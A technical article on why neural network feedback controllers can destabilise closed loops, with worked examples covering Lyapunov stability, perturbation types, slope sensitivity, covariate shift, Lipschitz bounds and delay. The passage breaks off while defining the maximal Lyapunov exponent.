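# Neural network controllers and small input perturbations: causes of closed-loop instability, and stability guarantees from Lyapunov functions and port-Hamiltonian structure

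## Feedback loops, neural network controllers and stability

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures a physical system, called the plant, and issues commands that move it towards a target. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which each one's output feeds into the other. In a neural network controller, a neural network computes the commands. Networks run fast and can represent control laws that no simple formula captures, but a small change in a network's input can produce a large change in its output. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) identify this sensitivity as a risk to closed-loop stability in *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control*.

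### One loop, from sensor to motor

A cart runs on a rail and carries a pole on a hinge. A motor pushes the cart left or right, and the task is to swing the pole up and hold it there. Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, ran a network controller on two such machines. The plant state x consists of four numbers: the cart's position p, its velocity, the pole's angle θ from upright, and its angular velocity. The command u is the motor voltage. With dots for rates of change, the equations of motion are

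m l cos θ · p̈ + (m l² + J) θ̈ − m g l sin θ = −C₃ θ̇

(M + m) p̈ + m l cos θ · θ̈ − m l sin θ · θ̇² = C₁ ṗ + C₂ u

M and m are the masses of the cart and the pole, l is the distance from the hinge to the pole's centre of mass, J is the pole's inertia about that centre, and g is gravity. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ describe friction and the motor. If the cart stands still and friction is negligible and the lean is small, the first equation reduces to (m l² + J) θ̈ = m g l θ, and the lean grows exponentially. For a point mass half a metre from the hinge, the lean doubles about every 0.16 seconds.

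Any plant of this kind fits the form ẋ = f(x, u), y = s(x), where y is the measurement and s describes the sensor. A computer, however, acts only at the ticks of a clock. Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, in *Computer Control*, describe the standard arrangement. Every h seconds a sampler reads the sensor, a converter turns the reading into a number of finite precision, and the program computes a command. A second converter with a hold circuit then keeps that command constant until the next tick. From one tick to the next the plant obeys

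x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)), y(k) = s(x(k))

The map F depends on the sampling period h. In an example from Wittenmark and colleagues, a disk-drive controller designed in continuous time behaves almost as designed when h is 0.3 time units but makes the loop unstable when h is 1.4. The cart-pole loop of Hose and colleagues runs at 20 Hz, so h is 50 milliseconds. In that time, the lean of the half-metre pole grows by a factor of 1.25 if the motor does nothing.

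### What a network controller computes

A feedforward network passes the measurement through a stack of layers:

z₁ = σ(W₁ y + b₁), z₂ = σ(W₂ z₁ + b₂), …, u = W_N z_{N−1} + b_N

The matrices W are the weights and the vectors b are the biases. Training adjusts both. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ, the layers would reduce to a single matrix and offset. Hose and colleagues used five layers of 50 tanh units, a network small enough to run on a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) used three hidden layers of 512 tanh units, with about 531,000 weights and biases in total, to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm.

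Such a network has no memory: u(k) = π(y(k)), and the same measurement always gives the same command. A controller with memory carries its own state ξ:

ξ(k+1) = χ(ξ(k), y(k)), u(k) = π(ξ(k), y(k))

In continuous time the first equation becomes ξ̇ = χ(ξ, y). Memory is useful when the sensor doesn't measure the full state. For example, if the sensor measures only positions, the controller has to infer velocities from successive readings.

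When a memoryless controller measures the full state, substituting its command into the plant model gives x(k+1) = F(x(k), π(x(k))) = G(x(k)). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for analysis. If the controller has memory, the same substitution gives a map on the combined state (x, ξ). In both cases, stability is a property of the map that the loop applies repeatedly. That map depends on the plant as well as the controller, so the same network can give a stable loop with one plant and an unstable loop with another.

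### Three ways to train one

In imitation learning, the network copies an expert, often model predictive control. At every time step, this program searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest predicted cost and applies only the first command. The search is slow, taking up to 733 milliseconds in the experiments of De Baecke and colleagues, while their network needed less than one millisecond on a graphics processor. With imitation, the heavy computation happens before the controller runs. Hose and colleagues used over 12,000 processor-core hours to solve the search problem for 368,000 starting states.

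Copying an expert has two known weaknesses. If the expert swings the pole up to the left from one state and to the right from a nearly identical one, a network that minimises squared error learns an action in between, which may not swing the pole up either way. The other weakness is covariate shift, in which small copying errors carry the plant into states that the expert's data never covered, where the network's output is unreliable. The usual remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), runs the trained network, records what the expert would have done in the states the plant visited, adds these answers to the data and trains the network again. De Baecke and colleagues refined this by querying the expert only where the network seemed to be going wrong. From 1,000 random simulated starts, expert and network both succeeded in 91.5% of cases, only the network in 4.2% and only the expert in 4.3%.

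Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designer defines a reward for each time step, and the algorithm tries commands and adjusts the network to favour those that earn more reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, treats the plant as a black box and estimates the direction of improvement from sampled rewards, which takes millions of interactions (Deng, 2026, *Backpropagating Through Simulation*).

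A designer with a differentiable simulator can compute the direction of improvement exactly, using backpropagation through time. The program simulates the closed loop for a fixed number of steps, adds up the cost, and applies the chain rule backwards through every step to find how each weight affected the total. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate train their controllers this way, averaging the cost over a sample of starting states. In tests of *E2E-Fly* (2026), a system for training quadrotor controllers, backpropagation converged in about 1,200 seconds and PPO in about 4,150, with the same network and rewards. The chain rule multiplies in another derivative of G at every step, so the product can vanish or explode over a long trajectory. Deng therefore cuts trajectories into segments.

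All three methods score the controller on a finite set of states or trajectories. Stability concerns what happens from every nearby state, for ever.

### Equilibrium, stability and the region of attraction

An equilibrium is a state x* at which the closed loop stays if undisturbed, so G(x*) = x*. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, gives the standard definitions. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance r > 0, there is a distance q > 0 such that every trajectory starting within q of the equilibrium stays within r of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and nearby trajectories converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium.

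A controller can bring a system to an equilibrium without making that equilibrium stable. Tedrake describes a pendulum controller that adds energy until the pendulum has just enough to reach the top. Almost every trajectory ends at the upright position, but a slight nudge there can send the pendulum through a full rotation before it returns.

The simplest loop has one state variable and the rule x(k+1) = a x(k), so x(k) = aᵏ x(0). The deviation dies out if |a| < 1, grows without limit if |a| > 1, and stays the same size if |a| = 1. The sign of a determines only whether the deviation changes sides at each step. A simplified one-variable model of the falling pole is x(k+1) = 1.25 x(k) + u(k). With the controller u(k) = −K x(k), a = 1.25 − K. A gain K of 0.1 is too small (a = 1.15), and 0.75 works well (a = 0.5). At K = 2.5 the controller reacts so strongly that a = −1.25, and the state overshoots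 further at each step. Only gains between 0.25 and 2.25 stabilise the loop.

The same rule shows why training over a finite horizon can leave a loop unstable. If a = 1.02 after training, a deviation of 0.001 grows to only 0.0067 over 96 steps, which barely affects the training loss, but it reaches 20 after 500 steps.

With several state variables, the matrix of derivatives of G at the equilibrium replaces a, and the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues replaces |a|. If that magnitude is below 1, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, but the size of the region of attraction cannot be determined from this test. Tedrake gives the example of the continuous-time system ẋ = −x + x³. Near zero, the linear term dominates and the state decays to zero. When |x| > 1, the cubic term is larger and the state moves away from zero without bound, so the region of attraction is the open interval from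 −1 to 1.

### Proving stability with an energy function

Engineers can rarely solve the equations of a nonlinear loop, and the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without solving them. A pendulum with friction, hanging down, shows the idea. Let φ be its angle from the bottom, ω its angular velocity and c > 0 the friction coefficient:

m l² ω̇ + m g l sin φ = −c ω

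Its energy, kinetic plus potential and set to zero at the bottom, is

H = ½ m l² ω² + m g l (1 − cos φ)

Differentiate along a trajectory, using φ̇ = ω:

dH/dt = m l² ω ω̇ + m g l sin φ · ω = ω (m l² ω̇ + m g l sin φ) = −c ω²

The energy never increases, but it stops decreasing for an instant at each turning point, where ω = 0. The pendulum can remain at ω = 0 only at an equilibrium, either hanging or exactly upright. At every other turning point, gravity sets it moving and it starts losing energy again. LaSalle's theorem gives the general form of this argument. The upright position has energy 2 m g l, so a pendulum that starts within half a turn of the bottom with less energy than that can never get over the top and must come to rest hanging. For a half-metre pendulum struck while hanging still, this covers any initial speed below 8.9 radians per second.

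A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. In discrete time, this last condition is V(G(x)) < V(x). For x(k+1) = a x(k), V = x² is a Lyapunov function exactly when |a| < 1, because each step multiplies V by a². If V decreases throughout a bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ ρ, trajectories that start in the set never leave it, and the set lies within the region of attraction.

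Mechanical energy does not work as a Lyapunov function for the upright pole, because potential energy is highest there. Another function is needed, and its form is not obvious when G contains a neural network. One approach still uses energy. If a motor applies a torque u to the hanging pendulum, the calculation above gives dH/dt = uω − cω², so the pendulum's stored energy never rises by more than the motor delivers. Control theorists call such a system passive, and a controller written in the same terms of stored, lost and exchanged energy has port-Hamiltonian form.

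### Four kinds of perturbation

Robustness to "perturbations" can mean four different things, and a guarantee against one need not cover the others. The one-variable loop separates them. Let d(k) be a disturbance on the plant and v(k) a measurement perturbation, an error added to what the controller reads. With u(k) = −K (x(k) + v(k)), the loop becomes

x(k+1) = (1.25 − K) x(k) − K v(k) + d(k)

A changed starting state alters only x(0), and no further disturbance enters the loop. With K = 0.75, a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0001 in ten steps. Asymptotic stability and the region of attraction describe this case.

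A measurement perturbation v enters at every tick, multiplied by the controller's gain K. If v never exceeds some size, the state eventually stays within 1.5 times that size when K = 0.75, and within 8 times when K = 2. An error that flips sign at every tick attains the factor of 8. Both loops are asymptotically stable, so asymptotic stability alone does not determine how much harm a bad reading can do. The L2 gain, which bounds the ratio of output size to input size, is one measure of this harm. Real sensors constantly produce measurement errors. *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024) identifies sensor rounding as a major obstacle to fast control, because computing velocity from positions measured close together in time amplifies the rounding error. An encoder with 4,096 counts per turn resolves 0.088 degrees, and over 4 milliseconds one spurious count looks like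 a speed of 22 degrees per second. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing controllers, can add fresh noise at every step, a sensor offset that lasts a whole episode, or an error chosen at each step to do the most damage within a set limit.

A disturbance such as a gust or a shove acts on the plant, and the controller still receives correct measurements of its effects. In the loop above, a constant d of 0.01 shifts the resting point to 0.02 when K = 0.75. Because the original equilibrium no longer exists, the useful guarantee is that the state stays near it. Tedrake proves such a guarantee for ẋ = −x + x³ + d. For any constant d between −¼ and ¼, a state that starts within 0.816 of zero stays within that distance. Noise on the command acts on the plant in much the same way. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)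 reports tests on a simulated running robot in which noise on the observations reduced reward more than noise of equal standard deviation on the commands. However, equal standard deviations do not necessarily mean equally strong perturbations, as the paper notes.

An error in the plant model changes the map F and can destabilise a loop even without disturbances. In the one-variable loop with K = 0.75, a stays above 1 if the motor delivers less than a third of the force its model predicts. Hose and colleagues found a gap of similar size on a commercial cart-pole. Its motor constant C₂ was 0.48 newtons per volt instead of the nominal model's 1.3, and the cart's effective mass was 0.87 kilograms instead of 0.51. The network trained on the nominal model never swung the pole up on this machine or on a second one, and fell into a repeating cycle. Once they corrected its output for each machine's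 measured parameters, it succeeded on both. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (Hose, Brunzema and colleagues, 2025) later automated the correction, using only 20 hardware experiments.

When De Baecke and colleagues ran their network on the physical pendulum, the pendulum swung up and balanced as in simulation, but the command oscillated at high frequency near the upright position. The pendulum stayed up despite the oscillation, which they attribute to sensor noise and remaining model error together. They suggest smoothing the command with a low-pass filter on the network's output.

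## Why trained controllers react strongly to small input changes

A network can match its expert's commands almost perfectly and still make the plant oscillate, because the training loss measures the error in the commands, while stability near an equilibrium depends on how steeply the command changes with the measurement.

### A close fit with the wrong slope

Take the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1 u(k) and the intended law u = −5x. The loop multiplier is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so every deviation halves at each step. Suppose that training produces a network that computes

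u = −5x − 0.05 tanh(400x)

The extra term never exceeds 0.05 in size. If the training states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is about 0.0025, or 0.03% of the mean square of the intended command, which most engineers would accept. But the extra term has slope −0.05 × 400 = −20 at zero, which brings the total slope to −25. The loop multiplier is then 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the equilibrium is unstable.

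A starting deviation of 0.0001 changes sign at every step and at first grows by about half each time. It reaches 0.0019 after eight steps and 0.0026 after twelve, and there the growth stops. The final size follows from looking for a state that the loop maps to its own negative:

0.5x − 0.005 tanh(400x) = −x, so x = 0.00333 tanh(400x), so x ≈ 0.0026

The command then alternates between about 0.052 and −0.052, four times what the intended law would apply at the same states.

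Because tanh flattens out, the extra term changes the next state by at most 0.005. The intended law halves the current state, so |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5 |x(k)| + 0.005, and the state ends up within 0.01 of zero wherever it starts.

The state would diverge if the steep slope continued outwards, because u = −25x multiplies every deviation by −1.5. If the slope levels off, the size of the oscillation depends on how far the steep part reaches. The term −5 tanh(4x) has the same slope at zero as −0.05 tanh(400x), but it levels off at 5 instead of 0.05, and the oscillation is a hundred times larger, about 0.26. On an unstable plant, a swing of that size can make recovery impossible. The falling pole of the previous section, x(k+1) = 1.25 x(k) + u(k), cannot be recovered once 0.25 |x| exceeds the motor's largest command.

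Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, work out when a small error in value is enough. Let Γ be the largest gap between the network's trajectory and the expert's from the same start. Suppose that a command error of size e moves the expert's loop by at most g·e. On its own trajectory, the network's error is roughly its error on the expert's trajectory, e₀, plus the slope of the error, e₁, times the gap. So

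Γ ≤ g (e₀ + e₁ Γ), which gives Γ ≤ g e₀ / (1 − g e₁) if g e₁ < 1

In the example, g = 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and e₁ = 20, so g e₁ = 4 and the bound fails. It would hold for any slope error below 5, but this threshold cannot be raised in general, because a slope error of +5 cancels the intended law and leaves a multiplier of 1. If the error instead makes the law steeper, the loop in this example remains stable for errors up to 15.

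Pfrommer and colleagues show that matching the expert's values is sufficient if the expert's loop suppresses small errors more than proportionally. Otherwise, they add the expert's derivatives to the training loss. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) had already added slope errors to the loss for networks in general, and limited the extra computation by comparing slopes along one random direction at a time. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the technique to the network that estimates future reward, and reduced errors in both value and slope on a one-dimensional control problem.

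However, a slope penalty acts only at the sampled states. In the tanh example, nearly all of the excess slope lies within 0.005 of zero, and a hundred states drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1 would all miss that band about 60% of the time.

### How one bad reading travels round the loop

Near zero, a controller with slope −s and a measurement perturbation v gives

x(k+1) = (1 − 0.1s) x(k) − 0.1s v(k)

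As in the falling-pole loop, the slope determines both the initial error in the state and the factor that multiplies it at every later step. The table shows the effect of a single reading that is 0.001 too high, taken when the plant is at rest at zero. All later readings are exact, and states are in thousandths.

| Step | u = −5x | u = −15x | u = −5x − 0.05 tanh(400x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −2.40 |
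| 2 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +2.52 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.38 | −2.57 |
| 4 | −0.06 | +0.19 | +2.58 |

The control law with slope −15 responds too strongly to a bad reading, but the resulting error still dies out in the closed loop. With the tanh network, a single bad reading starts an oscillation that continues indefinitely.

When every reading has an error, the errors in a stable linear loop can add up to a deviation of at most 0.1s / (1 − |1 − 0.1s|) times the largest reading error. This factor is 1 for s = 5 and s = 10, 3 for s = 15, and 19 for s = 19. A steep controller isn't necessarily bad, since the loop with s = 10 has the same factor as the one with s = 5 and removes any deviation in a single step.

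### Layers multiply slopes

By the chain rule, the slope of a feedforward network is a product:

W_N D_{N−1} W_{N−1} … D₁ W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix of activation-function slopes, which lie between 0 and 1 for tanh and ReLU. If each of five weight matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of 2, the network's slope can reach 32, and with a factor of 3 it can reach 243. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) describes the product of these factors as a simple but often very loose upper bound. The true slope is usually smaller, because the directions of greatest stretch rarely line up and saturated units contribute nothing. Still, an ordinary training loss has no term that keeps the product small.

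Data preparation can also make a controller more sensitive to small input changes. Engineers commonly divide each measurement by its standard deviation in the training data. If an expert held the plant nearly still, so that its recorded velocity had a standard deviation of only 0.05 metres per second, the controller's slope with respect to velocity is 20 times the network's slope with respect to the scaled input.

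Researchers first studied this sensitivity in image classifiers. In 2013 and 2014 they discovered adversarial examples, pictures with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer. A picture gives the network thousands of inputs, so the effects of small changes to each can add up. If each of 10,000 pixels shifts by 0.001 in the harmful direction and the output has slope 0.1 with respect to each, the output moves by 1. A controller that reads four numbers has far fewer inputs for an attacker to change. Unlike a classifier's mistake, however, a controller's mistake affects the next input it receives.

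### Optimal laws that jump

Sometimes the control law that the network is meant to learn is itself steep. For the plant ẋ = u with |u| ≤ 1, the fastest way to reach zero is to command −1 whenever x is positive and +1 whenever x is negative, which is called bang-bang control. The command jumps at zero, so it has no finite slope there. A computer that applies this law every 0.1 seconds sends the state back and forth across zero in steps of 0.1 forever.

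Swinging up a pendulum produces similar jumps where the expert switches from pushing left to pushing right. The cost of each plan changes smoothly with the state, but the better plan changes abruptly where the two costs cross. Barbara and colleagues trained an ordinary network with PPO on this task, with torque limited to 1 newton metre, and plotted its command against angle and velocity. The torque changed sign across sharp boundaries, so a small error in either measurement near a boundary can reverse the command. A network with a limit on its slope earned nearly the same reward, so the jumps contributed little to performance.

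A network trained to imitate a control law with jumps may switch at a slightly different state from the expert. Between those two states, the network and the expert give very different commands. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out that this mismatch can make the closed loop unstable. It proposes smoothing the expert first, then training the network to match both the values and the slopes of the smoothed expert.

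### Limits set by the plant

Some plants amplify measurement errors under any controller. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated cart-pole whose controller receives only the horizontal position of one point on the pole. The task gets harder as that point moves down the pole. If the point were at the hinge, the controller would have to infer the pole's lean entirely from the cart's motion.

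Two growth factors determine the limit. One is p, the factor by which the pole's fall grows in each time step. The other is q, the growth factor of a motion in which the cart and pole move together so that the watched point stays still and the sensor registers nothing. For every linear controller that stabilises the linearised plant, the worst-case ratio of the watched point's motion to the sensor noise is at least

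(pq − 1) / |q − p|

Related results extend the limit to nonlinear controllers. For the simulated one-metre pole, sampled 50 times a second, p is 1.066. If the controller observes a point 0.9 metres up the pole, q is 1.198 and the amplification is at least 2.1. At 0.7 metres, q falls to 1.114, closer to p, and the amplification is at least 3.9.

Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train controllers on either the exact position, estimates from depth images, or estimates from colour images. The typical error was 0.03% of the position's range for depth images and 0.25% for colour images. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the pole stayed up for ten seconds.

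| Height of watched point | Exact | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A classical controller, designed to minimise worst-case amplification on a model fitted to data, showed the same decline. With exact readings, its success rate fell from 76% at 1.0 metres to zero at 0.7 metres. The plant and its sensor are therefore a more likely cause than the network. Noise amplification cannot be the whole explanation, because both controllers failed at 0.7 metres even without noise. Xu and colleagues conjecture that on such plants only nearly optimal controllers receive enough reward to learn from.

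### Fragility from optimal design

Even a linear controller with no neural network in it can be optimal and still fragile. The linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator minimises a quadratic cost and measures the full state. It guarantees that the loop stays stable if the plant's gain is half what the model predicts, or if the loop has up to 60 degrees of additional phase lag. But engineers often have to estimate the state from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter, the linear estimator with the smallest mean squared error. Combining the LQ regulator with this filter gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the LQG regulator does not guarantee any gain or phase margin.

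The proof is a counterexample with two state variables and two design weights, one for the cost function and one for the noise. If both weights are 1, the loop becomes unstable when the plant's gain is 5.6% higher than in the model. If both are 1,000, a gain 0.09% higher is enough. The controller is optimal for its model in every case, but the cost function does not penalize sensitivity to errors in that model.

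Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove a related trade-off for the estimator alone. In their setting, a learned map turns camera images into position measurements, and a linear filter estimates the state from them. The designer learns the noise level from training data, but the real level may differ, for example in rain. A one-variable case shows what happens. Let

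x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + w(k), y(k) = x(k) + v(k)

where w has variance 1 and v has variance r. The filter predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction by a fraction α of the difference between the reading and the prediction. Its long-run mean squared error is

E = [(1 − α)² + α² r] / [1 − 0.81 (1 − α)²]

The sensitivity is the rate at which the error E rises with the noise variance r, which is α² / [1 − 0.81 (1 − α)²]. The Kalman filter designed for r = 1 uses α = 0.60 and has an error of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.41 at that variance. A filter with α = 0.3 has a larger error, 0.96, but a lower sensitivity, 0.15. If the real noise variance is 4, the error rises to 1.83 for the Kalman filter and 1.41 for the filter with α = 0.3. The two filters are equally accurate at a variance of about 2.4.

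For the general case, Al Makdah and colleagues minimize the filter's sensitivity while keeping its error below a chosen limit. At the optimum, the gradients of sensitivity and error with respect to the filter's gain point in opposite directions, so no small change of the gain can reduce both. They also show that each limit has exactly one best filter. The lowest achievable sensitivity therefore falls strictly as the permitted error rises, and the Kalman filter has the lowest error and the highest sensitivity of these optimal filters.

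In a simulated vehicle-tracking task, the Kalman filter tracked better at the expected noise level, but a more robust filter tracked better when the noise variance was 25 times higher. The trade-off also appeared with camera errors from a driving simulator, even though those errors did not follow the normal distribution that the theorem assumes. The theorem covers only linear filters and their average performance under a changed noise level, so it does not show that an accurate network must be vulnerable to a single, deliberately chosen error. The evidence for the complete closed loop is numerical.

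An engineer can separate these causes by testing the expert on the same plant with the same perturbations. If the expert tolerates them and the network doesn't, the cause is the network's slope or its training data. If both fail, a comparison with the plant's limit shows whether a less aggressive design could help or the plant needs a better sensor.

### States that training never covered

A finite training horizon can hide slow growth, as in the loop with multiplier 1.02. Discounting can hide it too. Reinforcement learning often sums rewards without a final step but gives later ones less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and a cost of x², a loop with multiplier 1.05 has a finite total cost, about 129 times the square of the starting deviation, even though the state grows without limit. The total becomes infinite only when the multiplier reaches 1/√0.9, about 1.054.

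Covariate shift is hard to avoid because a good expert keeps the plant close to its intended path, so the demonstrations contain few examples of recovery from deviations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this shift can be serious even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

Their proof starts from two plants, each with two state variables and its own expert. In the demonstrations only the second variable moves, and there the two plants and experts behave identically. The network therefore cannot learn from the data how to respond to the first variable. If its response to that variable is a, then for one choice of the plants' parameters the first variable is multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a on one plant and by −0.875 + a on the other. These multipliers differ by 2.375,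 but the stable range from −1 to 1 is only 2 wide, so any value of a makes at least one of the plants unstable.

Simchowitz and colleagues build on this pair to construct problems on which every smooth, deterministic imitator can fail. Over H steps, the imitator's error in use can be at least on the order of 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling; for 100 steps, this factor is about 130. In their simulation, the controller performed worse as training continued, even though the validation loss fell, and sending no command worked better than any learned controller.

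The result applies only when the learner doesn't know the plant, since a designer with a model of the plant could reject every controller that destabilises it. It also fails if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's path. Without a model or such demonstrations, a perfect fit to the training data doesn't guarantee stability. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) constructs a linear example in which a controller with zero training loss can have an error that grows exponentially with time.

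Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, looked for this growth in trained robot controllers. In simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added a small error to one command and compared the run with an identical one without the error. A state counted as stable if the difference between the runs shrank at a rate of at least a factor of two over 24 steps, and as unstable if it grew at least that fast. Even when the controller could react at every step, only 3 to 88 states per task counted as stable, while hundreds did not.

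Most of the growth came early. When the controller replayed recorded commands from demonstrations of a lifting task, 70% of states counted as unstable over the first 8 steps but 21% over 24 steps. The tanh loop also shows fast growth followed by a plateau, although on a robot the cause may be contact and geometry. Goyal recommends training on perturbed states together with the commands that recover from them.

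Another approach is to keep the plant near the training data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) treats a network that estimates position from images as a sensor. The network's error is at most its error at a nearby training point plus a slope times the distance from that point. This distance also depends on the error, because wrong readings push the plant away from its path. The bound on Γ has the same circular dependence, and Dean and colleagues handle it in the same way, by designing the controller so that the product of the two effects stays below one. Their guarantee needs a known linear plant and dense samples around the training points.

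Work from late 2026 examines how a network changes its own operating conditions. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, simulated a joint with the dynamics

x(k+1) = 1.05 x(k) + 0.15 x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k)

Lippi trained a network to learn a correction from 150 samples, collected while a conventional controller followed a slow wave of amplitude 0.3. At that amplitude the cubic term is at most 0.004, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.025, but at x = 1 it is 0.15. Lippi then froze the network, added its correction to the conventional controller and demanded larger movements. The loop diverged in 64 of 100 runs. Because the task changed along with the controller, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the shift that the network itself caused.

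In the 36 runs that stayed bounded, the frozen network had a mean squared tracking error of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone and 0.004 for a network that kept learning during operation. When that learning network had a high learning rate and no limit on the size of each update, its error rose to 19. Learning during operation adds a second feedback loop, in which the weights determine which states the plant visits and those states determine the next change to the weights. Galatolo and Lippi (2026) analyse this loop in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*. At an equilibrium, the training gradient must average to zero over the states that the controller itself produces, rather than over a fixed data set as in ordinary training. They prove that the weights and the distribution of states converge together from starting points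 near the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. They verify the conditions of this result for a noisy cubic plant, with only the network's last layer adapting.

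## Measuring a controller's sensitivity and limiting its slope

A network with a narrow steep patch near the equilibrium can pass every check on its training data, so an engineer needs to measure the slope itself. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

Lip(π) = max ‖π(y₁) − π(y₂)‖ / ‖y₁ − y₂‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The Lipschitz constant depends on the units. If a sensor reports an angle in degrees instead of radians, the controller's slope with respect to that angle is 57 times smaller, although the loop behaves as before. Two Lipschitz constants are therefore comparable only if both controllers receive the same measurements on the same scale.

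### Bounding the slope from below and from above

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Barbara and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. In practice, engineers compute lower and upper bounds on it instead.

For the lower bound, a program picks an input y and a small change v, computes ‖π(y + v) − π(y)‖ / ‖v‖, and adjusts both along the gradient of this ratio until the ratio stops rising. Every value it finds is a slope that the network has, but the search can miss a steep patch. The network −5x − 0.05 tanh(400x) from the previous section has a slope of −25 at zero, but at x = 0.05 its slope differs from −5 by less than 10⁻¹⁵, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that difference away. A search that starts there with a tiny v cannot improve the ratio and returns 5. Running many searches, with some starting at the equilibrium,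 helps.

The simplest upper bound is the product from the previous section, which multiplies the largest stretch factors of the weight matrices, called their spectral norms. A small network shows how loose the product can be:

u = tanh(x) − tanh(x − 2)

The network's first weight matrix has the entries 1 and 1, and its second has 1 and −1. Each matrix has norm √2, so the product bound on the slope is 2. The network's steepest slope is 0.93.

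A tighter bound uses the fact that the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. Let Δx be a change in the input, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ the resulting changes in the two hidden units. Each hidden change lies between 0 and Δx, so Δ₁(Δx − Δ₁) and Δ₂(Δx − Δ₂) are never negative. Multiplying out confirms that

Δx² − (Δ₁ − Δ₂)² = (Δx − Δ₁ − Δ₂)² + 2Δ₁(Δx − Δ₁) + 2Δ₂(Δx − Δ₂)

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change Δ₁ − Δ₂ is never larger than Δx, and the slope is at most 1. For a larger network, a semidefinite program finds the multipliers (both 2 in this example) that give the smallest bound. Semidefinite programs are optimisation problems over matrices that standard software solves reliably, but they require much more computation as the number of hidden units grows.

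### Simulating delay and worst-case readings

The next test connects the network to a simulated plant and adds faults. Delay is a good first fault, because every real loop has some and steep controllers tolerate it badly. Suppose the controller of the falling pole, x(k+1) = 1.25 x(k) + u(k), acts on a reading that is d steps old, so that u(k) = −K x(k−d). Deviations die out only if every solution z of

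z^(d+1) − 1.25 z^d + K = 0

has magnitude below 1. The table gives the gains that satisfy this condition.

| Delay in steps | Gains K that stabilise the loop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| 4 or more | none |

The controller with K = 0.75 keeps the loop stable with one step of delay but not with two. Delay lowers the largest stabilizing gain but does not change the smallest, so if the delay is long enough, no gain can stabilize an unstable plant.

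The second fault is a measurement perturbation chosen at each step to do the most harm within a size limit. Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested a small wheeled robot that drove round an indoor track. Chosen perturbations made it leave the track in 17 of 19 runs, and random ones of the same size did so in none of 5.

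Such a test should record safety violations separately from reward, as their simulated driving task shows. Under the strongest perturbations, the average number of steps per run on which the car exceeded its speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93, but its reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

Fan and colleagues also tested controllers that other researchers had hardened. Training on perturbed readings protected well against random errors but little against deliberately chosen ones. Penalising the controller for changing its command when readings were perturbed worked better. On one task, this cut the number of steps with violations from 96.8 per run to 0.8. On a simulated drone, however, penalties of this kind came with a drop in reward from 1,137 to 553 in runs without disturbances.

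### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

Delay and worst-case errors test particular faults. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures a general property of the closed loop: how fast two runs from almost the same state separate. Let δ(t) be the difference between the runs after t steps. The exponent is

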